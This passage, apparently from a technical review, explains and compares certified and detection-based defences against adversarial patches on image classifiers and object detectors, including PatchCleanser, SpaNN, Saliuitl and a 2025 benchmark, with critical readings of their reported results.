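Certification takes even more computation, because two patches can occupy more than 100 billion combinations of positions in an image of 600 by 1,000 pixels. Xiang and colleagues therefore used only 200 VOC images and checked one in 2,500 of the possible pairs of positions. Against two patches that each covered 0.5% of the image, recall was 51.7% for far patches, 24.6% for close patches and 5.1% for patches over the object. They present the experiment as a proof of concept. Strictly speaking, the objects counted in these figures have no certificate, since an attacker could choose an unchecked pair of positions.

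### PatchCleanser: the counterpart for classifiers

PatchCleanser, from much the same research group, applies this approach to image classifiers. The earlier *Minority Reports Defense* (McCoyd, Park and colleagues, 2020) used it only to raise an alarm. It moved a grey square slightly larger than the largest expected patch across the image and classified each version. A group of neighbouring positions with a different label from the rest suggested that the square had covered a patch there. PatchCleanser adds a way to decide which label to trust, so it can return an answer.

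In the first round, PatchCleanser covers part of the image with each of 36 square masks in turn. If all 36 versions get the same label, it returns that label. Otherwise, it runs a second round for each mask that produced a minority label, keeping that mask in place and adding each of the 36 masks in turn. If all of these versions get that same minority label, PatchCleanser returns it. If no minority label passes this test, PatchCleanser returns the majority label from the first round.

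Suppose a patch makes a classifier label a banana "toaster". The mask that hides the patch gives "banana", and adding a second mask elsewhere doesn't change the label, so PatchCleanser accepts "banana". Another mask leaves the patch visible but gives "lemon". In the second round, one of the added masks hides the patch and gives "banana", so the labels disagree and PatchCleanser rejects "lemon". Themis doesn't have this check, so it would have to rely on its vote.

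The certificate requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under every possible pair of masks. If it does, the correct label always passes the second round, because once the first mask hides the patch, adding a second gives the same image as masking the clean one twice. A wrong label never passes, because one of the second masks hides the patch and the classifier then gives the correct label. The first-round versions can't all agree on a wrong label either, since at least one of them hides the patch.

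On ImageNet, PatchCleanser with a Vision Transformer classified 83.9% of clean images correctly, compared with 84.8% for the same network without a defence. It certified 62.1% of images against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels, while the best earlier method certified 26.0%. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends PatchCleanser to images with several labels, still describes it as the best certified defence for single-label classifiers.

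Unlike ObjectSeeker, PatchCleanser needs an upper bound on the patch size when it runs, because the bound determines the size of the masks. For an image n pixels wide, a patch up to p pixels wide and k masks along each axis, the distance s between neighbouring masks and the mask width m are

s = ⌈(n − p + 1) / k⌉ and m = p + s − 1

With n = 224, p = 32 and k = 6, the masks are 64 pixels wide and start 33 pixels apart, so every patch up to 32 pixels wide fits inside at least one mask. But a 40-pixel patch covering pixels 30 to 69 doesn't fit inside any mask, because the first mask ends at pixel 63 and the second starts at pixel 33. The guarantee therefore no longer holds.

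Overestimating the patch's size is safer than underestimating it. If the defender assumes the patch has four times its true area, PatchCleanser's accuracy on clean images hardly changes, but it can certify fewer images.

ObjectSeeker doesn't need the size bound because a detector may return any number of boxes. It can keep the results from all the covered images, and one good box is enough. A classifier must return a single label, and PatchCleanser's proof requires that label to be correct under every pair of masks. Few images could meet that condition with masks as large as ObjectSeeker's, because the masks would often hide the main object completely.

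## SpaNN and Saliuitl: many thresholds instead of one

ObjectSeeker does not have to recognise a patch, but by default it runs the detector 121 times per image. SpaNN and Saliuitl look for strong activations, as Themis does, but they apply a series of thresholds to the same feature map and examine how the result changes from one threshold to the next. SpaNN only detects attacks, while Saliuitl also tries to recover the output.

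### The objection to a single threshold

Byrd Victorica and colleagues extend their criticism of Themis to Jedi, Z-Mask and even ObjectSeeker, which all use thresholds whose best values depend on the data set, the model or the attack. An attacker who knows a saliency threshold can also design a patch that stays below it.

To show how much the choice matters, they made three attacked versions of each of 3,334 random ImageNet photographs, with one, two and four patches. They ran ResNet-50 on all the images and counted the "important" neurons, those with an activation of at least β times the maximum, for values of β between 0 and 1. They also divided each image into windows and counted those with an entropy of at least β times the highest in the image.

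The counts for clean and attacked images are far apart at some values of β and overlap at others. A detector that relies on a single count therefore works only if its designer picks β from the right range. However, the complete curves of count against β have clearly different shapes for clean and attacked images, whatever the number of patches.

Smaller samples from INRIA, Pascal VOC and CIFAR-10 gave similar results. The neuron-count curve for clean INRIA pictures was closer to the curves for attacked pictures from both INRIA and CIFAR-10 than to the curve for clean CIFAR-10 pictures. A count that is normal in one system may therefore be a sign of an attack in another. The network seems to matter more than the pictures, since INRIA and VOC, both tested with YOLOv2, gave similar curves.

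The experiment is good evidence that the threshold matters, but not that a single threshold is always inadequate. It tests simple counts rather than complete defences, and Jedi does not define its threshold as a share of the maximum entropy. With well-chosen thresholds, Themis did slightly better than SpaNN in one of the tests below. Byrd Victorica and colleagues also had a stake in the result, because they designed SpaNN and Saliuitl.

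### Thresholds that adapt to the image

Jedi and PAD calculate a new threshold for each image. Byrd Victorica and colleagues acknowledge this in their paper on Saliuitl, but still call these thresholds fixed because each image gets a single value and the defence treats everything above it as suspicious.

The threshold is "fixed" in the unusual sense that the rule for calculating it stays the same. Jedi always uses the same statistics from clean images and the same tolerance weight. PAD always uses the 80th percentile of the heat values. An attacker who knows the rule can calculate the threshold for any picture and try to keep the patch below it. This may be difficult with PAD, because the patch stays below the threshold only if enough of the picture is hotter than the patch.

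SpaNN also has fixed settings. Its thresholds are always the same fractions of the strongest activation, and a final cut-off determines which scores cause an alarm. But an attacker has to make a whole set of curves look normal instead of staying below one value.

### How SpaNN works

SpaNN processes an image in five steps:

1. Run the network and add up the responses of all the filters in the first convolutional layer at each position. This gives a single feature map, M.
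2. For each threshold β, make a binary map with a 1 wherever the activation is at least β · max(M) and a 0 everywhere else. The default is 20 thresholds, from 0 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05.
3. Group the ones in each binary map into clusters with an algorithm called DBSCAN.
4. Record four quantities for each map: the number of ones, the number of clusters, the average distance between points in the same cluster (averaged over the clusters), and the standard deviation of this distance across clusters.
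5. Rescale each of the four resulting curves to run from −1 to 1, and feed them to a small neural network that gives a score between 0 and 1.

DBSCAN finds dense groups of points without being given the number of groups in advance. A core point has at least a set number of points within a set distance. Core points within that distance of each other form a cluster together with their neighbours, and DBSCAN discards all other points as outliers. SpaNN uses a distance of 1 and a minimum of 4 points, counting the core point itself. A neuron is a core point if at least three of the four neurons directly above, below, left and right of it are also ones, so isolated neurons and thin lines never form a cluster.

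An invented example with three thresholds illustrates the curves. In the clean feature map, activations are close to zero except in a 3-by-7 rectangle of neurons. A 3-by-3 block at one end of the rectangle has activations of 40, a plus sign of five neurons at the other end has 24, and the rest of the rectangle has 12. The attacked map is the same, except that a patch elsewhere adds a 4-by-4 block with activations of 100. The cut-offs are therefore 10, 20 and 30 for the clean map, and 25, 50 and 75 for the attacked one.

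| Map | β | Ones | Clusters | Average distance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.25 | 21 | 1 | 2.78 | 0 |
| Clean | 0.5 | 14 | 2 | 1.50 | 0.13 |
| Clean | 0.75 | 9 | 1 | 1.63 | 0 |
| Attacked | 0.25 | 25 | 2 | 1.89 | 0.25 |
| Attacked | 0.5 | 16 | 1 | 2.14 | 0 |
| Attacked | 0.75 | 16 | 1 | 2.14 | 0 |

At β = 0.5, the two maps have almost the same number of ones, and at β = 0.75 they both have one cluster. The curves differ more clearly. As β rises, the number of ones falls steadily in the clean map, but in the attacked map it falls once and then stays at 16. The patch raises the maximum and therefore every cut-off, so the background disappears early. The number of clusters also peaks at a lower threshold in the attacked map. Byrd Victorica and colleagues found both patterns in real images.

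The example also suggests why the number of patches matters so little. A second, identical patch elsewhere in the map would raise the number of ones to 41, 32 and 32 and the number of clusters to 3, 2 and 2. But after rescaling, all four curves would be the same as with one patch.

### SpaNN's detection accuracy

Byrd Victorica and colleagues trained the small network separately for each data set, using clean images and copies of them with a single patch added. For object detection, they trained it on a printable patch by Thys and colleagues and tested it on "Princess", a naturalistic patch made with a diffusion model. For classification, the attack optimises a new patch for every image, so the network had not seen those test patches either.

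The table shows detection accuracy, the share of images that a defence correctly labels as clean or attacked. Half of the images were clean, so guessing would give about 50%. The last column gives the most accurate of the other defences, which were NAPGuard and alarm-only versions of Themis, Jedi and ObjectSeeker (for object detection only).

| Data set | Patches | SpaNN, effective attacks | SpaNN, ineffective attacks | Best other defence, effective attacks |
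|---|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA | 1 | 90.15% | 92.12% | 87.88% (Themis) |
| INRIA | 2 | 95.08% | 95.81% | 92.62% (Themis) |
| VOC | 1 | 86.13% | 84.78% | 80.45% (Themis) |
| VOC | 2 | 91.15% | 89.00% | 83.52% (Themis) |
| ImageNet | 1 | 96.66% | 96.35% | 97.66% (Themis) |
| ImageNet | 2 | 96.64% | 96.64% | 82.98% (Jedi) |
| ImageNet | 4 | 97.33% | 97.65% | 88.70% (NAPGuard) |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 98.76% | 98.51% | 95.01% (Themis) |
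| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 98.84% | 98.91% | 82.81% (NAPGuard) |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 99.76% | 99.75% | 93.43% (NAPGuard) |

SpaNN's accuracy against effective attacks was at least 86.13% for object detection and 96.64% for classification. It was about as accurate when the patch failed to change the output, because SpaNN uses only an early layer. A guard could therefore learn of an attempted attack before one succeeds.

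The INRIA results are based on few images. The Princess patch was effective on 66 of the 288 test images (22.9%), so SpaNN's lead over Themis with one patch is three images out of 132. The lead on VOC is more reliable because it is based on about 1,400 effective attacks. Byrd Victorica and colleagues used the best-performing setting for each defence.

SpaNN also detected attacks better than NAPGuard on 14 patch designs from the GAP dataset that neither had trained on. But these tests included only 38 clean images, too few to measure false alarms well.

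### Do the extra thresholds help?

Byrd Victorica and colleagues tested SpaNN with 4, 10, 20 and 50 thresholds. On VOC, with the patch used in training, accuracy against single patches was 88.0%, 91.4%, 95.7% and 92.7% respectively. They suspect that the small network overfits with 50 thresholds, meaning it learns accidental details of its training images. On ImageNet, accuracy rose only from 93.4% with 4 thresholds to 96.9% with 50. They did not try one threshold, which would have been the most direct test of their argument.

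Another experiment, in the supplement to the Saliuitl paper, casts doubt on the role of the clusters. Byrd Victorica and colleagues replaced the four curves with a single curve, the number of ones in the binary map at each threshold. On ImageNet, the recovery rate against single patches fell only from 88.7% to 88.1%. On INRIA it stayed at 59.1%, although the lost prediction rate rose from 1.5% to 3.0%. Another version used the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis of each binary map and did about as well. In a map of zeros and ones, these statistics depend only on the share of ones, so this version had no information about the neurons' positions either.

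Most of the signal therefore seems to be in how many neurons exceed each level, not where they are. This supports using many thresholds but weakens the explanation that the method works by detecting dense clusters. The clusters may still help a little, since in the tests of SpaNN itself, removing any of the four quantities lowered the best accuracy on three of the four data sets.

### Training without patches

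Byrd Victorica and colleagues also trained a version of SpaNN on clean images only. For each clean image, they gave the small network a set of random curves labelled as an attack, so that it would learn to flag anything unlike a clean image. NutNet's training on noise blocks serves a similar purpose.

With 20 thresholds, the version trained only on clean images had an accuracy against single patches of 93.8% on ImageNet and 97.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with 96.6% and 98.6% for the ordinary version. For object detection, the fairest comparison uses the Princess patch, which neither version had seen. Across effective and ineffective attacks combined, the ordinary version was correct about 91.7% of the time on INRIA and 85.2% on VOC, compared with 87.5% and 71.7% for the version trained only on clean images. Training on examples of attacks is therefore not essential, but it makes a large difference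 on VOC, even when the test uses a different patch.

### How Saliuitl restores the output

Saliuitl begins with the same kind of detection as SpaNN. If the score is below the alarm cut-off, it returns the network's original output. Otherwise, it starts the recovery stage, which goes through the thresholds again from highest to lowest:

1. Find the clusters of important neurons at the current threshold.
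2. Mark all the pixels in the image that feed into these neurons.
3. Inpaint the marked area, which means filling it in smoothly from its surroundings.
4. Run the network on the altered image and compare the output with the previous one.
5. Move to the next lower threshold, unless a stopping rule applies.

At the highest thresholds, Saliuitl inpaints only the areas with the strongest activations. Each lower threshold adds to the inpainted area, and Saliuitl stops once the important neurons would cover at least half of the image. It inpaints all the clusters together, so additional patches don't require additional runs, whereas Themis covers its candidates one at a time.

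For object detection, Saliuitl adds each newly found object to its list and continues. In the invented example, the two highest thresholds inpaint only the patch, and the lowest also inpaints the 3-by-3 block. If that block belongs to a pedestrian, the detector may find the pedestrian at the first step and lose them again at the last, but the pedestrian stays on the list. A false object that a patch created in an appearing attack usually stays on the list too, because the procedure is designed to add missing objects, not to remove false ones.

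For classification, Saliuitl stops as soon as the label changes and returns the new label. Suppose a patch makes the network label a banana "toaster". If the first inpainting removes half the patch and the label becomes "lemon", Saliuitl returns "lemon", even if the next step would have given "banana". Unlike PatchCleanser, it has no second round of checks.

To see how much inpainting limits recovery, Byrd Victorica and colleagues replaced the marked pixels with the originals from the clean image, which a real defender wouldn't have. The recovery rate against single patches rose from 59.1% to 63.6% on INRIA and from 88.7% to 93.3% on ImageNet. More than a third of the INRIA attacks still succeeded with perfect inpainting, so most failures must come from missed alarms or from marking the wrong pixels.

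### What the two methods still assume

Both methods require a convolutional network because they need a feature map from one of its shallow layers. Byrd Victorica and colleagues leave other designs, such as vision transformers, for future work. Both methods also detect a patch only if it changes the activations in that layer enough to alter the curves. An attack that worked without doing so would go undetected, and Saliuitl would not attempt recovery.

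The defender also has to choose the alarm cut-off. For their main results on Saliuitl, Byrd Victorica and colleagues tried 100 values and reported the best one for each type of attack. They tuned the other defences as well, so the comparison is not one-sided, but a real defender cannot choose a cut-off for an attack that has not happened yet.

Finally, both defences require training the small network for each new setting, usually with examples of attacks, and the thresholds cannot change afterwards. Byrd Victorica and colleagues call this retraining SpaNN's main limitation. It needs little data (123 pictures and their attacked versions were enough for INRIA), and they argue that it is easier than tuning thresholds by hand. But SpaNN and Saliuitl still depend on the data set and model, which both papers criticise in other defences, although they handle this dependence through training instead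 of manual tuning.

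## Patches whose appearance the defence has not met

All the methods described so far, except those that cover parts of the picture in turn, rely on a patch's content having some recognisable property, such as high entropy, strong activations or a poor match with its surroundings. Their designers mostly tested them on a few patches, each choosing their own pictures, patch sizes and detectors. The results are hard to compare and don't show whether any of these properties holds for patches the designers had not seen. The 2025 benchmark by Zheng and colleagues tests many defences in the same way, and several other studies use patches or scenes that differ more sharply from the usual ones.

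### A common test for many defences

The benchmark covers 11 defences. Nine appeared in earlier sections: SAC, PAD, NAPGuard, NutNet, LGS, Z-Mask, Jedi, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker. The other two are Ad-YOLO, which trains a YOLO detector to recognise "patch" as an extra class, and DIFFender, which uses a diffusion model to find and repaint patches. The benchmark does not include Themis, SpaNN or Saliuitl.

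Zheng and colleagues used 13 attack methods and 11 object detectors to make 94,000 images with 94 "types" of patch, where a type is a patch made with one attack method against one detector. According to their supplement, eight of the methods have a patch for every detector, which makes 88 types, and the other five methods have six between them. Each patch appears in 1,000 images. For hiding attacks, the images come from INRIA and MS COCO, and every labelled person carries the patch.

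The collection is less varied than you might expect from the number 94. Of the eight methods used against every detector, three are versions of T-SEA that differ only in how they update the patch, and two are versions of an attack designed for clothing. Only two produce naturalistic patches, both of dogs. An average over the eight methods therefore mostly reflects results for patches that don't look like ordinary pictures.

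Each patch is tested on the detector it targets, so the attacker knows the detector but, in the main test, not the defence. NAPGuard was already trained on the GAP dataset, and SAC used the network its designers had trained. DIFFender's published code was incomplete, so Zheng and colleagues had to rebuild parts of it, which may have affected its results.

The table gives the AP for people under hiding attacks, averaged over the detectors, and the lowest AP for any combination of attack and detector. It leaves out the two certified defences, which were tested separately.

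| Defence | Mean AP | Lowest AP | Detector with the lowest AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | 76.53% | 55.79% | DDETR |
| PAD | 76.12% | 40.99% | CenterNet |
| NAPGuard | 75.94% | 46.93% | DDETR |
| LGS | 71.58% | 29.55% | DDETR |
| Ad-YOLO | 63.12% | 26.59% | DDETR |
| SAC | 60.88% | 20.62% | DDETR |
| Jedi | 58.85% | 18.96% | DDETR |
| Z-Mask | 56.71% | 6.43% | DDETR |
| DIFFender | 56.23% | 11.98% | DDETR |

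Without a defence, the mean AP was 30.74% under attack and 92.70% on clean images. The three best defences are within 0.6 percentage points of each other, although they work in different ways. NutNet learned what clean images look like, NAPGuard was trained on patches, and PAD required no training.

### Why the lowest score matters

An attacker can try several published methods and keep the one that works best, and a defence's mean score overstates its protection against such an attacker. With YOLOv2, for example, NAPGuard had a mean AP of 64.78%, but its AP ranged from 72.87% against T-SEA to 47.48% against TC-EGA, one of the two clothing attacks.

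PAD and NutNet have almost the same mean AP, but PAD's lowest AP is about 15 points lower because of a single detector, CenterNet. On the other ten detectors, PAD's AP never fell below 53.67%, so the two defences are close there. NutNet's mean AP on YOLOv7 was 63.66%, slightly below the 65.14% reported without a defence.

Most of the lowest scores are on DDETR, which uses a transformer, because the attacks worked best on it. Its mean AP without a defence was 4.56%, so Jedi's 18.96% is an improvement even though it is below the overall undefended mean.

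The true worst case may be lower than any figure in the table, because the minimum evidently covers only the eight attacks used against all detectors. In a separate test with AdvCloak, an attack that the benchmark used against only two detectors, the AP with SAC was 4.17%, compared with 20.62% in the table.

Zheng and colleagues also tested one appearing attack, a patch that YOLOv2 mistakes for a person. Here AP measures how well the false detections succeed, so a lower value means a better defence. PAD and NutNet reduced it to zero on all six detectors tested. On YOLOv2, NAPGuard reduced it from 35.43% to 1.04%, while SAC and Jedi reduced it to 18.23% and 19.26%. On YOLOv3 and SSD, SAC slightly increased it. These results suggest that PAD and NutNet do not depend on the attacker's goal, but the evidence is limited because it comes from a single patch.

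### Why naturalistic patches are hard to find

Wu and colleagues designed NAPGuard on the assumption that naturalistic patches are hard to find because their harmful fine detail resembles the surroundings. Zheng and colleagues argue instead that the difficulty lies in the data distribution, the range of images that a defence has learned to recognise.

The table shows the average precision (AP) for individual attacks with four of the defences. AdvPatch is the printable patch of Thys and colleagues, GNAP is the GAN method of Hu and colleagues, and DM-NAP uses a diffusion model.

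| Attack | No defence | SAC | PAD | NAPGuard | NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 36.57% | 48.79% | 73.55% | 79.21% | 68.03% |
| TC-EGA | 44.41% | 58.75% | 72.78% | 68.20% | 80.16% |
| AdvPatch | 33.89% | 52.37% | 68.36% | 74.36% | 72.32% |
| GNAP (naturalistic) | 73.48% | 73.47% | 83.15% | 81.26% | 80.50% |
| DM-NAP (naturalistic) | 71.23% | 71.42% | 84.59% | 74.01% | 81.32% |

The defences improve AP much less against the two naturalistic attacks, and Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that such patches evade them. But these attacks also lower AP much less, so there is less to restore. If a defence can at most restore the clean AP of 92.70%, it can gain about 56 points against T-SEA but only 19 against GNAP.

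The share of lost AP that each defence restores is a fairer measure. PAD restores 59% to 66% for the first three attacks, 50% for GNAP and 62% for DM-NAP, so it works almost as well against naturalistic patches as against the others. SAC restores 22% to 31% for the first three and almost nothing for the naturalistic ones. NutNet restores 56% to 74% for the first three, but only 37% for GNAP and 47% for DM-NAP. NAPGuard restores 40% for GNAP but only 13% for DM-NAP, although naturalistic patches made up most of the designs in its training data.

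The undefended figures also cast doubt on the overall mean of 30.74%. Even if the other three attacks had reduced the AP to zero, the mean over all eight would be 32.4%. The defended figures agree with the overall results, averaging 76.5% over the five attacks for both PAD and NutNet. The 30.74% mean therefore probably comes from a different selection of attacks, and it makes the defences' improvement look larger than it was.

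#### Two measurements

Zheng and colleagues first compared how much fine and coarse detail the patches contain. They found little difference in fine detail between naturalistic patches and the others, and concluded that fine detail cannot explain why one kind is harder to find.

They then measured how much the images differ as a group, using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A standard image network turns every image into a list of features, and the FID compares the features of two sets of images:

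FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean features of the two sets, Σ₁ and Σ₂ are their covariance matrices, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With only one feature, the formula becomes (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where σ is the standard deviation. If the feature has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 in one set, and a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in the other, the distance is 4 + 1 = 5. Two sets with the same mean and spread have a distance of zero.

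In Zheng and colleagues' supplement, the distances between T-SEA, TC-EGA and AdvPatch range from 57 to 75 for patches made against Faster R-CNN. The distances from these three attacks to the two naturalistic attacks range from 149 to 173. A network trained on patches from the first three would have seen little that resembles the naturalistic patches.

The TC-EGA patch for YOLOv2 is an exception because it is not naturalistic, but it also fits this explanation. Its distance from the other four is between 142 and 247, and it got past NAPGuard and Ad-YOLO particularly well. It differs from the other patches, as the naturalistic ones do.

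However, the distances explain the results of some defences better than others. With Faster R-CNN, the naturalistic patches are also further from clean images (156 and 159) than the other patches (91 to 127). NutNet flags whatever differs from clean images, so it should detect naturalistic patches more easily, but it restored a smaller share of the loss for them. The FID may be the wrong measure here, because it compares whole patches, while NutNet examines small blocks.

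The comparison of fine detail doesn't fully refute Wu and colleagues either. They claimed that the fine detail in naturalistic patches looks more like the background, not that there is less of it. Two patches can have equal amounts of fine detail and still blend into the same background to different degrees. Both explanations could be partly right, since one is about which part of a patch makes the attack work and the other is about which patches a trained defence will recognise.

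### Training on more varied patches

If these defences struggle because the patches differ from those in their training data, training on more varied patches should help. Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard on their own collection, but held out AdvCloak and AdvTshirt, two attacks designed for clothing. The table shows the AP before and after retraining.

| Attack | In the training data | SAC | Ad-YOLO | NAPGuard |
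|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | Yes | 51.8% → 71.6% | 66.6% → 72.5% | 83.6% → 86.3% |
| TC-EGA | Yes | 58.2% → 71.4% | 63.5% → 70.9% | 68.5% → 85.3% |
| AdvPatch | Yes | 56.5% → 73.3% | 65.5% → 72.1% | 78.5% → 85.1% |
| GNAP | Yes | 70.0% → 76.9% | 72.9% → 78.5% | 79.0% → 85.4% |
| DM-NAP | Yes | 68.5% → 76.5% | 69.3% → 76.8% | 71.4% → 85.7% |
| AdvCloak | No | 4.2% → 71.3% | 18.3% → 22.4% | 52.2% → 73.2% |
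| AdvTshirt | No | 34.3% → 64.5% | 8.2% → 37.5% | 50.2% → 70.9% |

The 21 improvements average 15.09 points, which Zheng and colleagues give as their main result. The average is about 9.6 points on the five attacks in the training data and about 28.7 points on the two attacks left out of it. The larger gain on unfamiliar attacks is encouraging but uneven. On AdvCloak, SAC gained 67 points, while Ad-YOLO gained only 4 and still missed most of the people.

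Retraining on other collections shows that the choice of patches matters more than their number. APRICOT has 60 patches and GAP has 25, but training on APRICOT lowered NAPGuard's AP on AdvCloak from 52.21% to 43.85% and on AdvTshirt from 50.21% to 41.27%. APRICOT's patches serve a different purpose, causing false detections, which may explain why they were poor examples. Training on GAP raised SAC's AP on AdvCloak to 63.19%. SAC could therefore achieve most of its largest gain without the new collection, although training on the new collection gave a higher AP on AdvTshirt (64.47%, compared with 45.06% for GAP).

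The training data in all of these experiments included naturalistic patches. The results for GNAP and DM-NAP therefore show that a defence can learn to handle naturalistic patches from examples, but they don't show that training on other kinds of patch prepares it for them. The two attacks that were left out of training hide people, as the training attacks do, and were tested on pictures from the same two sources as the training data.

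### Driving scenes and printed patches

A familiar kind of patch can become hard to find when the scene changes. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* tests PAD and NAPGuard on images from self-driving research, where pedestrians fill much less of the frame than in INRIA. The test uses a single new attack, whose patch was trained on INRIA images.

The paper defines a successful attack more strictly than most: the image must contain at least one person whom no reported box touches. A box around just the person's head would make the attack fail, because a car could still brake in response. The table shows the attack success rate before and after PAD, so lower is better for the defender.

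| Data set | Average image size in pixels | Before PAD | After PAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA | 631 × 647 | 23.25% | 18.02% |
| KITTI | 1,234 × 373 | 38.37% | 50.68% |
| BDD100K | 1,280 × 720 | 60.04% | 57.32% |
| nuImages | 1,600 × 900 | 54.44% | 48.05% |
| A2D2 | 1,920 × 1,208 | 43.12% | 48.40% |

PAD made the attack more successful on KITTI and A2D2 and reduced its success by only 3 to 6 points on the other two driving sets. It often missed the patch or covered only a small part of it, perhaps because its settings remove small hot areas in the last round of erosion. In a full-size A2D2 image, that removes areas narrower than about 45 pixels, and a patch on a distant pedestrian's chest can easily be narrower than that.

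Missing the patch does not by itself explain the increase, because it would leave the success rate unchanged. But some pixels pass PAD's threshold in every image, so when PAD misses the patch, it may black out something else, such as a building. If PAD blacks out a pedestrian, that person counts towards the attack's success rate.

Even on INRIA the improvement was modest. The attack may not account for all of the remaining 18%, since patches of random noise scored between 16% and 23% on the same measure, averaged over the other data sets. The paper attributes the better results on INRIA to both defences having been trained on it. This is partly true of NAPGuard, whose training images include INRIA backgrounds, but PAD has no training. For PAD, the size of the people and patches is a more likely explanation.

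NAPGuard's patch-detection AP was nearly perfect on INRIA and between 43% and 58% on the driving sets. Averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which requires tighter boxes, it fell to 76.64% on INRIA and to between 13.90% and 20.95% on the driving sets. NAPGuard therefore often found only part of a patch.

Printing also changes a patch's appearance. Zheng and colleagues printed 30 of their patches and took 540 frames of them with a phone from 3, 6 and 9 metres away, in different light and from different angles. The defences that did well on digital images generally did well here, but many others overtook PAD. PAD could still find and remove the patches, but it also tended to mistake people for patches and cover them. The defences did worst when the patch was within 30 degrees of facing the camera, where AP was 30% to 50% lower than at other angles.

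The result for PAD casts doubt on its theory. Jing and colleagues expected that a printed patch would lose its difference in image quality but remain unrelated to its surroundings. A person may also be unrelated to the background, so without the difference in quality, the stronger of its two clues, PAD may not be able to tell the person from the patch. PAD did better than Jedi and SAC in Jing and colleagues' own video test, so the outcome seems to depend on the scenes and patches.

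### Patches that people can hardly see

Naturalistic patches look like ordinary pictures, but people can still notice them. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, tested patches that blend into the photograph. They showed pairs of clean and attacked images to 28 people with a background in machine learning. The participants picked out the attacked image in 4.2% of cases, compared with 94.5% for an attack that only limits how far each pixel may change.

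Dutta and Zhang then tested six defences on ImageNet photographs, using the classifier ResNet-50 and patches that covered 14% of each image. The table shows the share of images that the classifier still labelled "toaster" after each defence, with the original toaster patch of Brown and colleagues for comparison.

| Defence | Original toaster patch | Low-visibility patch |
|---|---|---|
| Jedi | 46.8% | 78.6% |
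| Jujutsu | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| SAC | 2.7% | 100% |
| Digital watermarking | 1.4% | 89.8% |
| DIFFender | 35.5% | 99.8% |
| DiffPAD | 33.2% | 98.6% |

Jujutsu and digital watermarking look for the regions that most influence the classifier's decision. DIFFender and DiffPAD, which is unrelated to PAD, both use a diffusion model. Jujutsu, digital watermarking and SAC almost completely stopped the original patch, but the new patch got past each of them at least 89.8% of the time. Jedi was the most effective defence against the new patch, but the attack still succeeded on more than three quarters of the images.

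Dutta and Zhang made these patches in advance to fool the classifier, not the defences. The defences failed because they detect conspicuous content, which the patches lacked. In about 70% of the attacked images, the region with the most influence on the label did not overlap the patch, which is direct evidence against the idea that a patch must always attract the network's attention.

The finding may not apply to every activation-based defence. Dutta and Zhang measured influence in the last layers of the network, while Themis, SpaNN and Saliuitl rely on the first or another shallow layer, and the test included none of these three. It also did not include PAD, but PAD assumes that patches are independent of the scene, and a patch made to blend into one particular photograph violates that assumption.

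The attack is also limited in practice because it makes a separate patch for each picture and works less well with smaller patches. In the tests above, it had full access to the classifier. Dutta and Zhang also tried it without that access on five other classifiers, using a substitute model and 12,000 queries. It succeeded on 89% to 97% of images, but any wrong label counted as a success, not just one the attacker had chosen. Printed versions succeeded about 70% of the time without special adaptation.

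### Clothing covered with an adversarial pattern

Some attackers cover most of a person's clothing with a repeating pattern instead of using a single square patch. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues call these patterns adversarial textures and argue that they need separate study because most defences have been designed only for patches. Among the attacks they consider, AdvTexture works from several viewing angles and AdvCaT looks like ordinary camouflage.

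A texture can differ from the patches a defence expects in size as well as appearance. It may leave no part of the person's body clean, so ObjectSeeker would have no clean view of the person to give the detector. A defence that finds the whole texture and blacks it out would hide most of the person too. The benchmark by Zheng and colleagues does not test this. It includes TC-EGA, which comes from the AdvTexture paper, but pastes the pattern onto people as a bounded patch.

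Li and colleagues train the detector itself on attacked images (adversarial training), which avoids the problem of finding the pattern. Their training images combine small, strong patches with faint changes over the whole picture. Training with patches alone gave poor protection against textures, and larger patches made the training less effective, possibly because they destroyed too much of the object. The faint changes expose the detector to attacks over a large area without hiding the object.

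Faster R-CNN trained this way reached an AP of 60.2% against AdvTexture and 56.4% against AdvCaT. The AdvTexture result is 29.7 points above the best earlier defence, which implies an AP of about 30.5% for that defence. However, Li and colleagues let the attacker take the defence into account, so the earlier defence's low AP reflects the attacker's knowledge as well as the unfamiliar pattern.

### What counts as "unseen"

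Researchers use "unseen" for tests that vary widely in difficulty. The patch may show a new picture but be made by a known method, it may be made by a new method, or the scene may differ from those the defence's designers had in mind.

Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, show how much can change even when the attack method is known. They took ten patches from one earlier collection, all optimised against the same three classifiers, and pasted them into photographs from ImageNet and COCO. They then trained simple patch detectors, each on clean images and images containing just one of the patches. Each detector passes features from an existing network, either VGG16 or a vision transformer, to a standard classifier that decides whether the image contains a patch.

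On new photographs with the same patch, the best combination was right about 99% of the time. For the other nine patches, the best average accuracy was 79.9% on COCO and 76.9% on ImageNet, both from the vision transformer with a simple linear classifier. The combination that did best on the familiar patch was among those whose accuracy fell the most, so a high score on familiar patches was a poor basis for choosing a detector.

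On COCO, the transformer-based detector's average accuracy on the nine unfamiliar patches ranged from 73% to 86%, depending on which patch it had trained on. When Kumar and Agarwal added natural types of image noise absent from the training data, the average fell to about 74% on COCO and 71% on ImageNet. Noise also made the attacks stronger. With Gaussian noise, the patches made ResNet-18 give the attacker's label 78.31% of the time, up from 46.11% without noise.

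These detectors are deliberately simple and had only one patch to learn from, so their accuracy is weak evidence about PAD, Jedi or a version of NAPGuard trained on dozens of patches. But the experiment separates recognising a known patch in a new photograph from recognising a new patch, which the benchmark partly mixes. Zheng and colleagues' 56,400 training images amount to 600 for each of the 94 patches, and the test set has the remaining 400 for each. Each patch therefore probably appears in both sets, so the retrained defences' results on familiar methods mostly show that they can recognise known patches in new photographs.

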